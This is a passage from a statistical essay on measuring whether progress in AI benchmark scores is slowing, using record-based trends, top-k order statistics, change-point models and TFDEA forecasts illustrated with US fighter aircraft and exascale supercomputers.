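| What changes | Slope of the running maximum | Expected best of 10 | 90% quantile |
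|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Releases quadruple every year | 12.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Weak models fall from 60% of releases to none in two years | 8.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Using a fixed number of draws does not correct for a changing mix of models. If 60% of releases are weak, ten random draws contain only about four serious attempts. For a similar problem, Cazals and colleagues suggest comparing post offices only with others that have a similar number of delivery points per unit length of route. An analyst could likewise draw only from AI models of similar size or price, but developers often keep the size secret.

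The method also can't account for private testing, because one published model may be the best of many versions. Changes in scoring error still matter too. If every release sits exactly on the trend and the scale of the error falls from 3 points to 1, the expected best of ten drops by 5.8 points at once and then rises at the old rate. This drop is easier to recognize than the year-long stall in a running maximum, but fitting a hinge, which allows no jumps, would still produce a false bend.

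### The best few of each period

Another approach keeps the k highest scores from each period, as Mabe and Smith did when they modelled the ten fastest women at each Chicago Marathon. The extra scores let the analyst measure the release-rate effect but don't remove it, because it steepens the trend in the top k as much as the trend in the record.

The gaps between the top scores can be used to estimate the scale β. For Gumbel releases, the average gap is β between the first and second scores, β/2 between the second and third, β/3 between the third and fourth, and so on. The average lead of the top k − 1 scores over the kth is therefore an estimate of β. The three best models of 2023 in the Epoch data scored 125.8, 121.9 and 119.2, so the estimate is (6.6 + 2.7)/2, or about 4.7 points. Its standard error is over 3 points, and the second-best model is a later version of the best, so this is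 only a rough check on the 3 points assumed so far.

With an estimate of β and a count N_t of the releases in each period, the analyst can fit the location

a + δt + c·max(0, t − τ) + β ln N_t

The last term accounts for growth in the number of releases, so c measures a change in the drift. The count should include only serious attempts, and the last term is correct only if the upper tail is exponential. A larger k gives more data but includes scores from further down the distribution, where the exponential form may no longer fit.

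Statisticians have published models that could be adapted for this purpose. *A change-point model for the r-largest order statistics* (2020) fits the distribution of the largest values before and after an unknown date and estimates how many of them to use. It reports a better fit than the usual model without a change, with examples including river levels and daily returns on the NASDAQ stock index. In *Regression models for change point data in extremes*, Nascimento and Assunção (2021), who also study river levels, allow several breaks and let the parameters in each period depend on other variables, which for AI could include the number of releases. According to Castillo-Mateo, tests also exist for changes in period maxima and in the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold.

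### Frontier methods as forecasts

Researchers have used frontier methods to forecast other technologies, such as fighter jets and computers. These products have several qualities that matter, so researchers use data envelopment analysis, which extends the linear program to several measures at once. It calculates how far each product exceeds or falls short of the best weighted mix of other products.

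Technology forecasting with this method, known as TFDEA, goes through the products in order of date. When a new product extends the frontier, the analyst calculates an annual rate of change from the size of the improvement and the time it took. The analyst then averages these rates and assumes the average will continue. Products that don't extend the frontier don't affect the rate, so TFDEA works with records in several dimensions and has the same weakness when the number of products grows.

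Inman, Anderson and Harmon compared it with an ordinary regression in *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982* (2006). They used 19 American fighters that first flew before 1960 to predict when seven later ones would first fly, based on their top speed, flying hours between failures, payload and missile range.

Their results imply that the frontier advanced by about 6.9% a year. The F-4E was 1.71 times as good as the 1959 frontier, an improvement that takes 8.0 years at this rate. The aircraft on that part of the frontier dated from 1956 on average, so the forecast was 1964. The F-4E first flew in 1967.

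| Aircraft | First flight | TFDEA forecast | Regression forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-4E | 1967 | 1964.0 | 1959.3 |
| F-14 | 1971 | 1977.0 | 1962.6 |
| F-5E | 1971 | 1978.0 | 1976.3 |
| F-15 | 1972 | 1974.0 | 1967.6 |
| F-16 | 1974 | 1971.8 | 1967.8 |
| F-18 | 1978 | 1976.4 | 1971.8 |
| F-20 | 1982 | 1977.8 | 1975.1 |
| Average error, in years | | 3.7 | 6.4 |

TFDEA's forecasts were closer for six of the seven aircraft. The regression fitted the early aircraft with an R² of 0.94, but it predicted dates that were too early for six of the later ones. A slowdown after 1960 could have caused this, but the TFDEA errors go in both directions, so they give little support for a slowdown.

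The average error of 3.7 years is still large. Guessing the true average date, 1973.6, for all seven aircraft would have given an average error of 3.8 years, although nobody in 1960 could have known that date. TFDEA therefore got the overall pace about right but did little to distinguish the aircraft from one another. The F-5E looked advanced partly because the four measures left out flying range, and its range was short.

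The forecasts for the F-14 and the F-5E, the two largest misses, are also not unique, because the linear program has more than one best solution and each can imply a different starting date. Lim, Anderson and Inman acknowledge in *Choosing Effective Dates From Multiple Optima in Technology Forecasting* that this can make results hard to reproduce. Sometimes the program has no solution for a new product, a problem that *Technology Forecasting Using DEA in the Presence of Infeasibility* (2018) tries to fix.

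The supercomputer forecast was more accurate. Lim, Anderson and Shott (2014) predicted in *Technological Forecasting of Supercomputer Development* that a machine would reach exascale, 10^18 calculations a second, between early 2021 and late 2022, and that it would be either a hybrid system or one built on manycore processors. Frontier, a hybrid system with four graphics processors for each ordinary processor, reached 1.1 exaflops in May 2022 (Kothe 2023, *Exascale Reflections*).

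According to OLCF's *The Road to Exascale* (2021), a 2008 expert survey concluded that exascale was unlikely by 2015 unless the technology changed direction, mainly because of power consumption. Its best forecast of power consumption in 2015 was more than three times the goal.

Lim and colleagues made their forecast six years later, with more data and a shorter forecast horizon. Their forecast is also a single success, and the date of such a machine depends on government budgets as well as technical progress. Like the fighter forecast, it assumed a constant rate of change, so it would have missed any break after the data ended.
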